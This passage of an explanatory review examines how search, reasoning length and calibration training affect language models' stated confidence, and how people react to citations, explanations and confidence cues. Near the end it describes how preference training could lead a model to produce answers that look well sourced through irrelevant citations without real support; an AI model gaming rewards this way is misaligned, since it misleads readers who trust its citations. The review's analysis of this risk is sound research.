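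The model seems to have learned to give up on most questions. Its scores on Natural Questions match those of a model that gave 100% confidence to about 31% of its answers and 0% to the rest, all of which were wrong. In that case, only 71% of the answers given at 100% confidence would have been right, and the low ECE does not reflect this overconfidence.

RLCR gives a model little incentive to try hard questions. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and reports that confidence accurately, trying earns an average reward of only 0.01, compared with zero for giving up. If the confidence term had a third of its current weight, the average reward for trying would be 0.07 (0.1 − 0.03).

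The researchers' own reward, the margin-separated calibration reward, widens the gap between right and wrong answers. For confidence q, it gives

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q².

A right answer therefore earns at least one point, and a wrong one earns at most zero. With this reward, ECE was 23% to 68% lower than with training for correctness alone, across three models and three sets of questions. The largest reduction, from 0.610 to 0.192, was for the three-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions not used in training. Accuracy rose in most cases and never fell by more than 0.7 points.

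The formula is closer to RLCR than it looks. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5, it equals

1.5 × (o − (q − o)² / 3),

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is RLCR with a third of the weight on confidence, multiplied by a constant. The researchers tested that lighter version too, and for the smallest model the results were nearly the same, with an ECE of 0.307 on Natural Questions compared with 0.303. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the model maximises its reward by stating

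q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

which is not its true probability. With β₁ twice as large as β₂, a model with an even chance of being right should state 67%. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from putting less weight on confidence, and a developer who uses the new formula should keep the two constants equal.

A better search engine helped about as much as the reward. In the main tests, the agents could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When Xuan and colleagues connected them to live web search, the smallest agent's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 34.8% to 76.2%, and its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.21, without any calibration training. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, the agent's average confidence was between 95% and 98% both times, so its ECE fell because more of its answers were correct, not because it became better at judging them. The result also counts against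 the idea that noisy search results cause poor calibration, since the researchers describe the live web as noisier than their Wikipedia copy.

### Relevant and irrelevant documents

Changing the search engine changes many things at once. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead controlled exactly which documents a model received. They asked short factual questions of two models with about seven billion parameters, Llama in English and Qwen in Chinese. They gave the models no documents, ten irrelevant ones, or one relevant document among irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning, as a page about the railway bridge resembles a question about the road bridge.

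The measures of confidence included the agreement among 16 answers to the same question and a percentage the model gave with its answer. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

| Documents | English, agreement | English, stated | Chinese, agreement | Chinese, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
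| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| One relevant, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

Giving the models a single relevant document greatly improved the agreement scores, and adding ten irrelevant documents to it hardly changed them. By this measure, the models were mostly underconfident when they had the relevant document and strongly overconfident when they had only irrelevant ones.

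Part of the improvement comes from better answers. In a test of Qwen that also covered refusals, the model answered 86% of questions correctly when it had one relevant document. Its Brier score was 0.08, better than the 0.12 it would have got by always stating 86%, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without documents, it answered 41% correctly, and its score of 0.245 was no better than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating 41%.

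Irrelevant documents did, however, improve the scores for stated percentages in both languages, and by a lot in English. But those scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer. In the same test, Qwen refused 3% of questions without documents and 36% with ten irrelevant ones, including over a third of those it had known how to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered fell from 41% to 17%. A model can get a good Brier score by giving low confidence to answers that are nearly all wrong, but the editor would prefer the correct answers it gave without the documents.

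Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring a model's uncertainty both with and without the documents. If uncertainty is low without them, the system can use that answer and ignore the search results. It considers refusing only when uncertainty is high in both cases. With ten irrelevant documents, the untrained model's rate of wrongful refusals was 28%, compared with 77% under a method that refuses whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The system needs more computation because it has to answer every question repeatedly, both with and without the documents.

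### Agents that browse the web

Jason Wei and colleagues set the pattern for browsing-agent benchmarks in 2025 with BrowseComp, whose questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese version, *BrowseComp-ZH*, with 289 questions. They report that search makes calibration worse, which they say agrees with the original BrowseComp results. For example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% when it could search.

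Its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% at the same time. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence also fell, from about 82% to 73%, so search seems to have reduced the model's confidence by less than its accuracy. The researchers suspect that unreliable pages overrode what the model already knew. DeepSeek's search product also ran only one round of searches per question, which is rarely enough for questions that combine several clues.

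The nine search products had an average calibration error of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models that answered without browsing, so the results do not support a general rule that search harms calibration. OpenAI's Deep Research had both the highest accuracy, 42.9%, and the lowest calibration error, 9%, so its average confidence can't have been above 52%. But more searching did not always improve calibration. ByteDance's Doubao got 18.7% right in its standard mode and 26.0% in its deep search mode, yet its calibration error rose from 37% to 61%.

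These comparisons are rough because the search products differ from the plain models in much more than search. The automatic grading instructions also treat a missing confidence figure as 100%, which could make a system that often omits one look overconfident.

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, removes some of these differences by giving every model the same search service and up to ten searches for each of 300 questions about Korea. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 46%, and had a calibration error of 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each got about 30% right, but their calibration errors were 18%, 27% and 38%. Models with the same search tool and almost the same accuracy can therefore differ by 20 points in calibration error. Since every model could search, the benchmark can't show how search affected their confidence.

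An overconfident agent's stated confidence can still help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open-weight models on BrowseComp. When the better one stated 90% to 94% confidence, it was right only 53% of the time. But the models were almost never right when their confidence was below 70%, and above 95% their accuracy was more than twice their average.

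The researchers used this to decide when an agent should try again. The agent starts over if its confidence is below a threshold, which they set with separate questions, and makes at most ten attempts. For this purpose, the confidence only has to rank the answers correctly. Retrying this way raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on BrowseComp from 34% to 52%, with an average of 3.8 attempts. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. When the agent also saw its rejected answers and had to give a different one, accuracy reached 54.5%.

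### When search helps a forecast

Forecasting questions allow a cleaner test of search, since no page can contain the answer in advance. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model forecast each question at five points between the opening and closing of betting, with and without web search. The search returned only pages from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the market price.

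The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier skill score:

BSS = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score).

A positive score means the model beat the market price. A gain of 0.5 from search means the model's Brier score fell by half the market's Brier score. This measure reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a gain could come from either.

| Topic | Average gain from search | Models that improved |
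|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Sports | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Financial markets | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Politics | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

Search improved the overall score of every model, but the effect depended on the topic. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages contain more useful information on some topics than on others. An agent can find last month's inflation figure or a list of injured players, while a search on a political question may bring up mostly opinion and rumour. The researchers did not examine the pages to check this explanation.

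Search also helped more just before betting closed, when the web probably had much more information about the likely outcome. It raised a model's score by 0.73 to 1.71 then, compared with a change of −0.08 to +0.21 soon after betting opened. The late gains also look large because the formula divides by the market's own Brier score, which is usually small by that point. With 30 questions per topic and no confidence intervals, the small losses in science and politics could easily be chance. The gains in macroeconomics and sports are more convincing because all ten models improved.

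The railway bridge and the inflation figure show that a search helps when it finds information that settles the question or narrows it down. When it finds only pages on the same subject, the model may become less accurate, and its confidence doesn't fall enough to match. The editor can't tell which of these happened by counting the sources behind an answer.

### Reasoning that considers alternatives

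Longer reasoning adds no outside evidence, but it can reveal reasons to doubt an answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination.

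QwQ, a reasoning model, and Qwen3 in its thinking mode have identical scores to three decimal places on all six question sets, so the researchers probably copied one set of scores by mistake. Leaving out Qwen3 still gives 27 of 30.

The reasoning models could be better calibrated without being more accurate. On TriviaQA, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 was 73% accurate, only one point better than the chat model, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 instead of 0.13. On another set of factual questions, a reasoning model based on GLM-4 was seven points less accurate than its chat counterpart and still better calibrated. The researchers also cut the reasoning traces off at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. As more of the trace became available, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved, while the chat models' calibration showed no steady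 improvement and sometimes got worse.

To find out which parts of the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues had another model remove one element at a time from the traces of a Qwen-based reasoning model. They gave the edited traces back to the reasoning model and asked again for its answer and confidence. To test the effect of the reasoning model's explicit assessment of its confidence, they cut off the end of the trace.

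| Reasoning trace | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

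Removing the alternatives and backtracking harmed calibration the most, though accuracy hardly changed. A trace about the bridge might suggest 1934, note that a different bridge opened that year, and return to 1932. The edited version would contain only the steps that lead to 1932, and a person reading it would probably be surer of the year too. The experiment shows that the model's confidence depends on the alternatives and backtracking in its trace. It doesn't show that a longer trace is better, since a long trace may contain no alternatives.

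A further experiment supports this reading. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of the trace did not reliably improve calibration, but three examples of reasoning with alternatives and second thoughts were enough to improve it in ordinary chat models. GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03.

*BrowseComp-ZH* has a comparison that can replace the doubtful Qwen3 results. A larger version of Qwen3, answering without search, had a calibration error of 80% with its thinking mode off and 67% with it on. Accuracy rose by only five points, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lower confidence. An error of 67% is still very large, and even the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

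### Guessing how confident the experts were

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to guess them. They also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning, from none to 24,576.

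With no reasoning, the model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. This rose to 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. The guesses also became too high on average. The researchers describe the model as 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21% at 384 tokens. A similar test with official classifications of cancer risks gave the same kind of result.

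This task measures how well the model judges the strength of the evidence on climate change, not calibration in the usual sense. Lacombe and colleagues call the model overconfident if it guesses "high" for a finding that the experts gave medium confidence, but they did not ask the model how sure it was of its guess. It could have been perfectly calibrated about its guesses by giving each a 40% chance of being right.

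The effect of the budget is also less consistent than the title suggests. The fall from 41.7% to 35.7% is a difference of 18 statements, and the largest budget did not reduce accuracy. The comparison included only one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger reasoning model, guessed 48.7% of the labels correctly, and its guesses were barely too high.

The same paper has the most striking result in favour of search. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, with the labels in brackets at the end of the statements, so a model could have searched for a statement's wording and copied its label. The experiment can't distinguish copying from weighing the evidence, so it provides little evidence about how search affects confidence when nobody has published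 the answer.

### The highest-effort model in KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), which introduced KalshiBench, provides the other evidence against longer reasoning. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi about events after their training data ended. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had the worst ECE, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

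The benchmark did not test GPT-5.2 at any lower effort, so it can't show what effect the extra reasoning had. The ECE is also suspect. The instructions asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, then the probability that the correct answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" with 90% confidence should therefore give 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50 only once. It apparently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

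| Model | Answers of "no" | Figures below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 15 points |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16 points |

Claude mostly followed the instruction, but the other four models often did not. The problem doesn't affect the last column, because Nel's average confidence counts both a 10% and a 90% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 15 points, and Qwen3 was slightly more overconfident.

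The three models that Nel describes as reasoning-enhanced still had larger gaps than Claude and DeepSeek. But those three models come from different companies and differ from Claude and DeepSeek in many ways besides reasoning. Running one model at several levels of effort, with a clearer question about its confidence, would be a much better test of the effect of longer reasoning.

### Which conflicts remain

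Search can make a small model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong, and agents are often far too confident on difficult browsing questions. These results don't show that sources cause miscalibration, because the same small agent was much better calibrated with a better search engine, and one relevant document was enough to make models underconfident. None of these experiments compared the same system with and without citations, so the claim that citing sources makes a model overconfident remains untested.

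The evidence of a conflict is even weaker for reasoning. Considering alternatives improves calibration, but extra length alone has no consistent effect. A developer who wants longer traces because they are easier to monitor therefore has little reason to expect worse calibration, at least with models like those tested.

A model's confidence seems to depend more on what it finds and whether it can tell when a step has failed than on whether it searched or how long it reasoned. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with three to seven billion parameters. Researchers could test whether a current commercial agent's confidence follows the evidence any better by giving it the same question with a relevant page, a misleading page and no page.

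## How people respond to citations, explanations and stated confidence

Even if an AI system's confidence followed the evidence perfectly, the guidebook editor would benefit only by printing the right dates and doubting the wrong ones. Many researchers instead measure how much people say they trust an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) separates trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, the behaviour of accepting or rejecting its answers. A link or an explanation can lead people to accept both more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether this helps them depends on how often the system is right.

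### The 2023 audit of search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They had 34 people rate the answers and then check the sources. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (citation precision). YouChat's recall of 11% lowered the average, while the other three engines averaged 65%. Yet before checking any citations, the raters had given the answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

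The audit's best-known result is a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness.

| System | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The paper does not state how many data points the correlation rests on, but it is almost certainly four, because these four pairs of averages give −0.96. With so few points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from nearly −1 to slightly above zero. The usefulness scores differ by only 0.28 points. The correlation describes four products from early 2023 and can't show that people generally prefer answers with worse citations.

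Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose from copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

### Citations that few people open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how citations affect trust. The 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number revealed a web address. Some participants got addresses from a web search for the answer, while others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

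In the study by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. They report that even random citations raised trust, but their regression supports this only weakly. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.13 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all these estimates look more precise than they are.

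The experiment's design gives a better reason to think that irrelevant citations can raise trust. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone hovered over it, and participants did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Even if every check of a random citation had lowered trust by a full point, the average would have fallen by only about 0.1. The gap of 0.27 between valid and random citations therefore probably comes mostly from differences between the two groups of people. Participants reacted to the number on the screen, and their reaction was small.

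Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues suggest that people may check an answer when they already doubt it, so this result doesn't establish that checking reduced their trust. People who checked a random citation did not trust later answers any less. Hovering over a citation revealed only an address, so a participant could be counted as checking it without reading the source.

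Other researchers have also found that people check few references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on every platform tested. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

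In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they needed to check them. When participants did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, so they could miss a mistake in the source.

### Votes from the public and from researchers

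Websites that let people compare AI systems provide much larger samples. A user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on models with web search. They modelled the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γd)).

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, d is how far answer A exceeds answer B on some feature, and γ is how strongly that feature affects the vote. If d is measured in standard deviations, as is usual in statistical models of this kind, a γ of 0.29 means that an answer one standard deviation higher on the feature has a 57% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model.

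In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar website for questions about scientific literature and collected 20,832 votes. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. The table shows how strongly each feature influenced votes on the two websites.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
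| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Included in the figure above |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On Search Arena, user preference correlated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues found that many irrelevant citations were to related pages, or accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source, which users would have trouble noticing without opening the page. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, so the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may partly reflect a preference for length. A language model labelled the citations as supporting or irrelevant, and the sample was only about 800 conversations.

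The researchers on SciArena favoured citations that supported the claim and marked down those that didn't. Expertise is a plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it. A researcher who sees an author and a year may recognise the paper and know it is about something else. The task may matter just as much, since people who ask about scientific literature usually want the references themselves. On Search Arena, only about a fifth of the questions were simple and factual, and someone who wants a recommendation or creative writing has less reason to look at the links. The two websites differ in both their users and their questions, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

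The categories could also explain some of the contrast. SciArena combines irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so a strong dislike of the contradicting ones could make the combined figure negative even if researchers tolerated the irrelevant ones.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, along with 169 comparisons by PhD annotators from the ResearchQA dataset. In the ResearchQA comparisons, an answer with one standard deviation more mismatched citations than its rival was 10.1 percentage points less likely to win.

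A mismatch here is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry with no number in the text. A careful reader can spot this without opening any sources, so the result shows that these annotators noticed untidy references but doesn't show whether they noticed unsupported claims.

In both datasets, people preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. On the SciArena votes, one standard deviation more citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, although Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations. The results may differ because the later analysis also accounts for variety, which separates the benefit of citing another paper from the clutter of citing the same one repeatedly.

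### Explanations and sources

Votes on which answer people prefer don't show whether they would act on a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each, they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. They could open Theta's sources but were asked not to search the web themselves.

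Theta's response came with an explanation, with three links, with both or with neither. Each participant saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
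| Difference (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction, and people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, about as many as when they had neither.

The differences in the first two columns are negative because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

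Sources alone worked best for a system that was wrong half the time, but would not for a more accurate one. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would end up with the right answer 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, because the explanation would more often persuade them of something true. The two designs would do equally well if Theta were right about 57% of the time. However, people might behave differently with a system they knew to be accurate, and the participants received no feedback on Theta's accuracy.

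Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Some of this difference may arise because people who open links differ in other ways from those who don't. That 37% is still low, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. With invented or misleading sources, the benefit might disappear or reverse.

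Sources also made people more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, sources without an explanation raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This helps reconcile the experiment with the one by Ding and colleagues, since a source can make people more confident in general and still stop some of them from accepting a particular mistake.

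Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. This difference may partly reflect the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

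Easier access to the evidence may help people judge whether claims are correct. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations for claims about a dataset opened a small window showing the analysis steps and their results. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the program code, perhaps because the window was easier to follow than code.

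### What people infer about a model's confidence

Most AI systems don't display a confidence percentage, so people have to judge a system's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities. Their 301 participants read questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

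People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models write explanations of three lengths, each opening with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When those words matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This benefit depends on the model having a useful confidence figure to express, which calibration training is meant to provide.

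Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People's overestimates might be smaller with a current model because more of its answers are right. The participants also could judge an answer only by its explanation, whereas the editor can look for another source.

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a 2025 pilot experiment on whether people check sources more often when a chatbot expresses doubt. Six people were given quiz questions with answers from a chatbot. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each had a button that opened either a relevant source or an unrelated one. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it did not. After opening a source, they accepted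 58% of answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

The increase in checking is large, but six people are too few to establish its size. Some of the other figures imply that, when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one. Unopened sources of both kinds would have looked the same, so this difference must be due to chance or a mistake in the figures.

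Sohn and colleagues measured whether people accepted an answer, not whether their final answer was correct. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong, but an answer with an unrelated source could still be right, so someone who rejected every such answer would have rejected many correct ones too. Before relying on phrases such as "I'm not sure", a developer would want a larger experiment that counted correct final answers and tested whether people start to ignore such phrases after seeing them many times.

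### How preferences can shape the model

People's preferences also affect what models learn to write. Developers often collect votes on pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Hou and colleagues point out that raters often get little guidance on what to consider, so the reward model has to infer the criteria from the votes. It can learn to favour any feature that is more common in winning answers, even if people didn't choose them for it.

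If a reward model learned exactly the weights from Search Arena, one standard deviation more supporting citations would add 0.29 to an answer's score, and one standard deviation more irrelevant citations would add 0.27. Supporting a claim requires finding a suitable page and keeping to its content, while any page on the same subject will do for an irrelevant citation. Training would reward the two almost equally, so the model being trained could learn to give answers that look well sourced without getting better at finding support. With the weights from SciArena, an irrelevant citation would lower the score.

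Expert votes may not be enough to prevent this, because a reward model given only the text of an answer can't check whether the cited page supports it. Hou and colleagues tested four language models, one of them a reward model, as judges of the ResearchQA answers, without giving them access to the sources. The researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and measured how much less often the judges preferred it. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years reduced the preference by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, although a link to the wrong page would usually harm a reader more than a wrong year.

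Preference training may also encourage the kind of explanations that made people accept Theta's mistakes. Kim and colleagues think models explain their answers by default because people tend to prefer longer responses. If so, training on those preferences favors explanations that make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

None of these researchers trained a model on the votes and then measured its citations, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer can counteract it by separately rewarding citations that an entailment model or a person has checked. Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clearer criteria and tools that show the relevant passage, and giving model judges access to the cited documents. Each judgement would take longer, but an irrelevant link would be much less likely to earn a reward.

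## Deciding what to check when checking is limited

Links and confidence figures help most when readers act on them, and most readers check very little. Suppose an AI system drafts a guidebook chapter with 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the editor has time to check 20. If the editor picks claims at random, she will find two errors on average. If eight of the errors are among the 20 claims with the lowest confidence, she will find eight by checking those. If the system gives every claim 95% confidence, she has no basis for choosing and will again find two on average.

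Discrimination helps the editor decide which claims to check, and calibration helps the editor decide how many checks are worth paying for. As before, a printed error costs £500 and a check costs £30, so a check is worth paying for if the claim has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. The table shows what happens if the editor follows this rule and trusts the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Checks bought | Errors found | Saving after the cost of checks |
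|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for the 20 doubtful claims, 97.5% for the other 80 | 20 | 8 | £3,400 |
| 90% for all 100 | 100 | 10 | £2,000 |
| 95% for the 20 doubtful claims, 99% for the other 80 | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| 95% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | £0 |

The system that gives 95% and 99% ranks the claims as well as the one that gives 60% and 97.5%. An editor who had already decided to check 20 claims would find eight errors with either system. But an editor who relied on the 95% and 99% to decide how many claims to check would check none.

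### Systems that combine the steps

A complete system would draft an answer and give each claim a source and a confidence score. A person or an automatic validator would check the doubtful claims, and the system would correct or drop those that failed. It would record the sources, scores and checks in its audit trail. Good sources make checks cheaper, so more of them are worthwhile. If a link cuts the cost of a check from £30 to £5, the editor should check every claim with a confidence below 99%, including the 80 at 97.5%.

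*Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DAVinCI that combines several of these steps. It first finds evidence for a claim, either a full passage or a short span that another model picks out. An entailment model then labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and assigns the label a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, normally 0.6, DAVinCI changes the label to "not enough information", which amounts to abstaining.

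Four entailment models labeled 2,287 claims from FEVER, which supplies the right evidence from Wikipedia. The table shows how often each version gave the right label.

| Entailment model | Verifier alone | DAVinCI, threshold 0.6 | DAVinCI, threshold 0.9 | Full-passage version | Short-span version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 42% | 48% | 45% | 48% | 36% |
| RoBERTa | 36% | 44% | 41% | 45% | 33% |
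| BART | 42% | 43% | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| RoBERTa with extra training data | 38% | 42% | 31% | 48% | 30% |

DAVinCI scored one to eight points higher than the verifier alone, but the verifier's scores were low, given that answering "refuted" every time would score 36%. On CLIMATE-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, accuracy rose by one to three points, to between 60% and 66%. About 65% of those claims are labelled "not enough information", so a system that always gave this label would do about as well.

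Rawte and colleagues did not remove parts of their method one at a time. Replacing full passages with short spans lowered scores on FEVER by 4 to 18 points, so the quality of the evidence clearly matters. The effect of the threshold is harder to isolate, because they say the main version uses short spans, yet its results are much closer to those for full passages. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered accuracy on FEVER by 3 to 11 points. They call applying this threshold confidence calibration, but a cut-off set by hand does not make stated confidence match accuracy.

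Confidence can also help a system choose its sources. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that retrieved documents made a Llama model more accurate but also more overconfident. The top-ranked document in the search was often not the most useful. Their system, CalibRAG, uses a separate forecaster to predict how likely a user is to make the right decision with a given document. CalibRAG ranks the documents by this probability and shows it to the user as its confidence.

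To train the forecaster, the researchers retrieved 20 documents for each question. A language model playing the user made ten decisions with each document, and the forecaster learned to predict the share it got right. CalibRAG was more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives they tested. However, real users may respond to documents and percentages differently from a simulated one.

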